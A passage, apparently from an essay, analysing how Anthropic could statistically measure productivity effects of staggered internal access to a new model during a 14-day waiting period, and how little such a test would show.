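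Chance variation is a problem too. If each group has 25 teams, and the change in a team's output from one fortnight to the next has a standard deviation of 30%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 8.5%. Anthropic could then reliably detect only effects larger than about 17%. Pooling four model releases would halve that threshold. It would be better still to choose randomly which capabilities teams get the model on day 15 and which on day 29, because the groups would then do similar work, but this would delay full use of the model by two more weeks.

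Even a well-run version would answer a narrow question. Like Hua's study of developers who lost access to Fable 5, it would compare a new model with the previous one rather than with no AI. It would also measure people's output, and two weeks is far too short to see whether the next generation of models improves faster. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough to compare the results of small training runs, including how many of the ideas researchers tried worked. Häggström dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate for safety. They are also short for measurement, but the company could learn something from them by keeping only a few new records. Brinsa reports that METR has already used one of the most important records, the date each internal model became available to most of Anthropic's staff.
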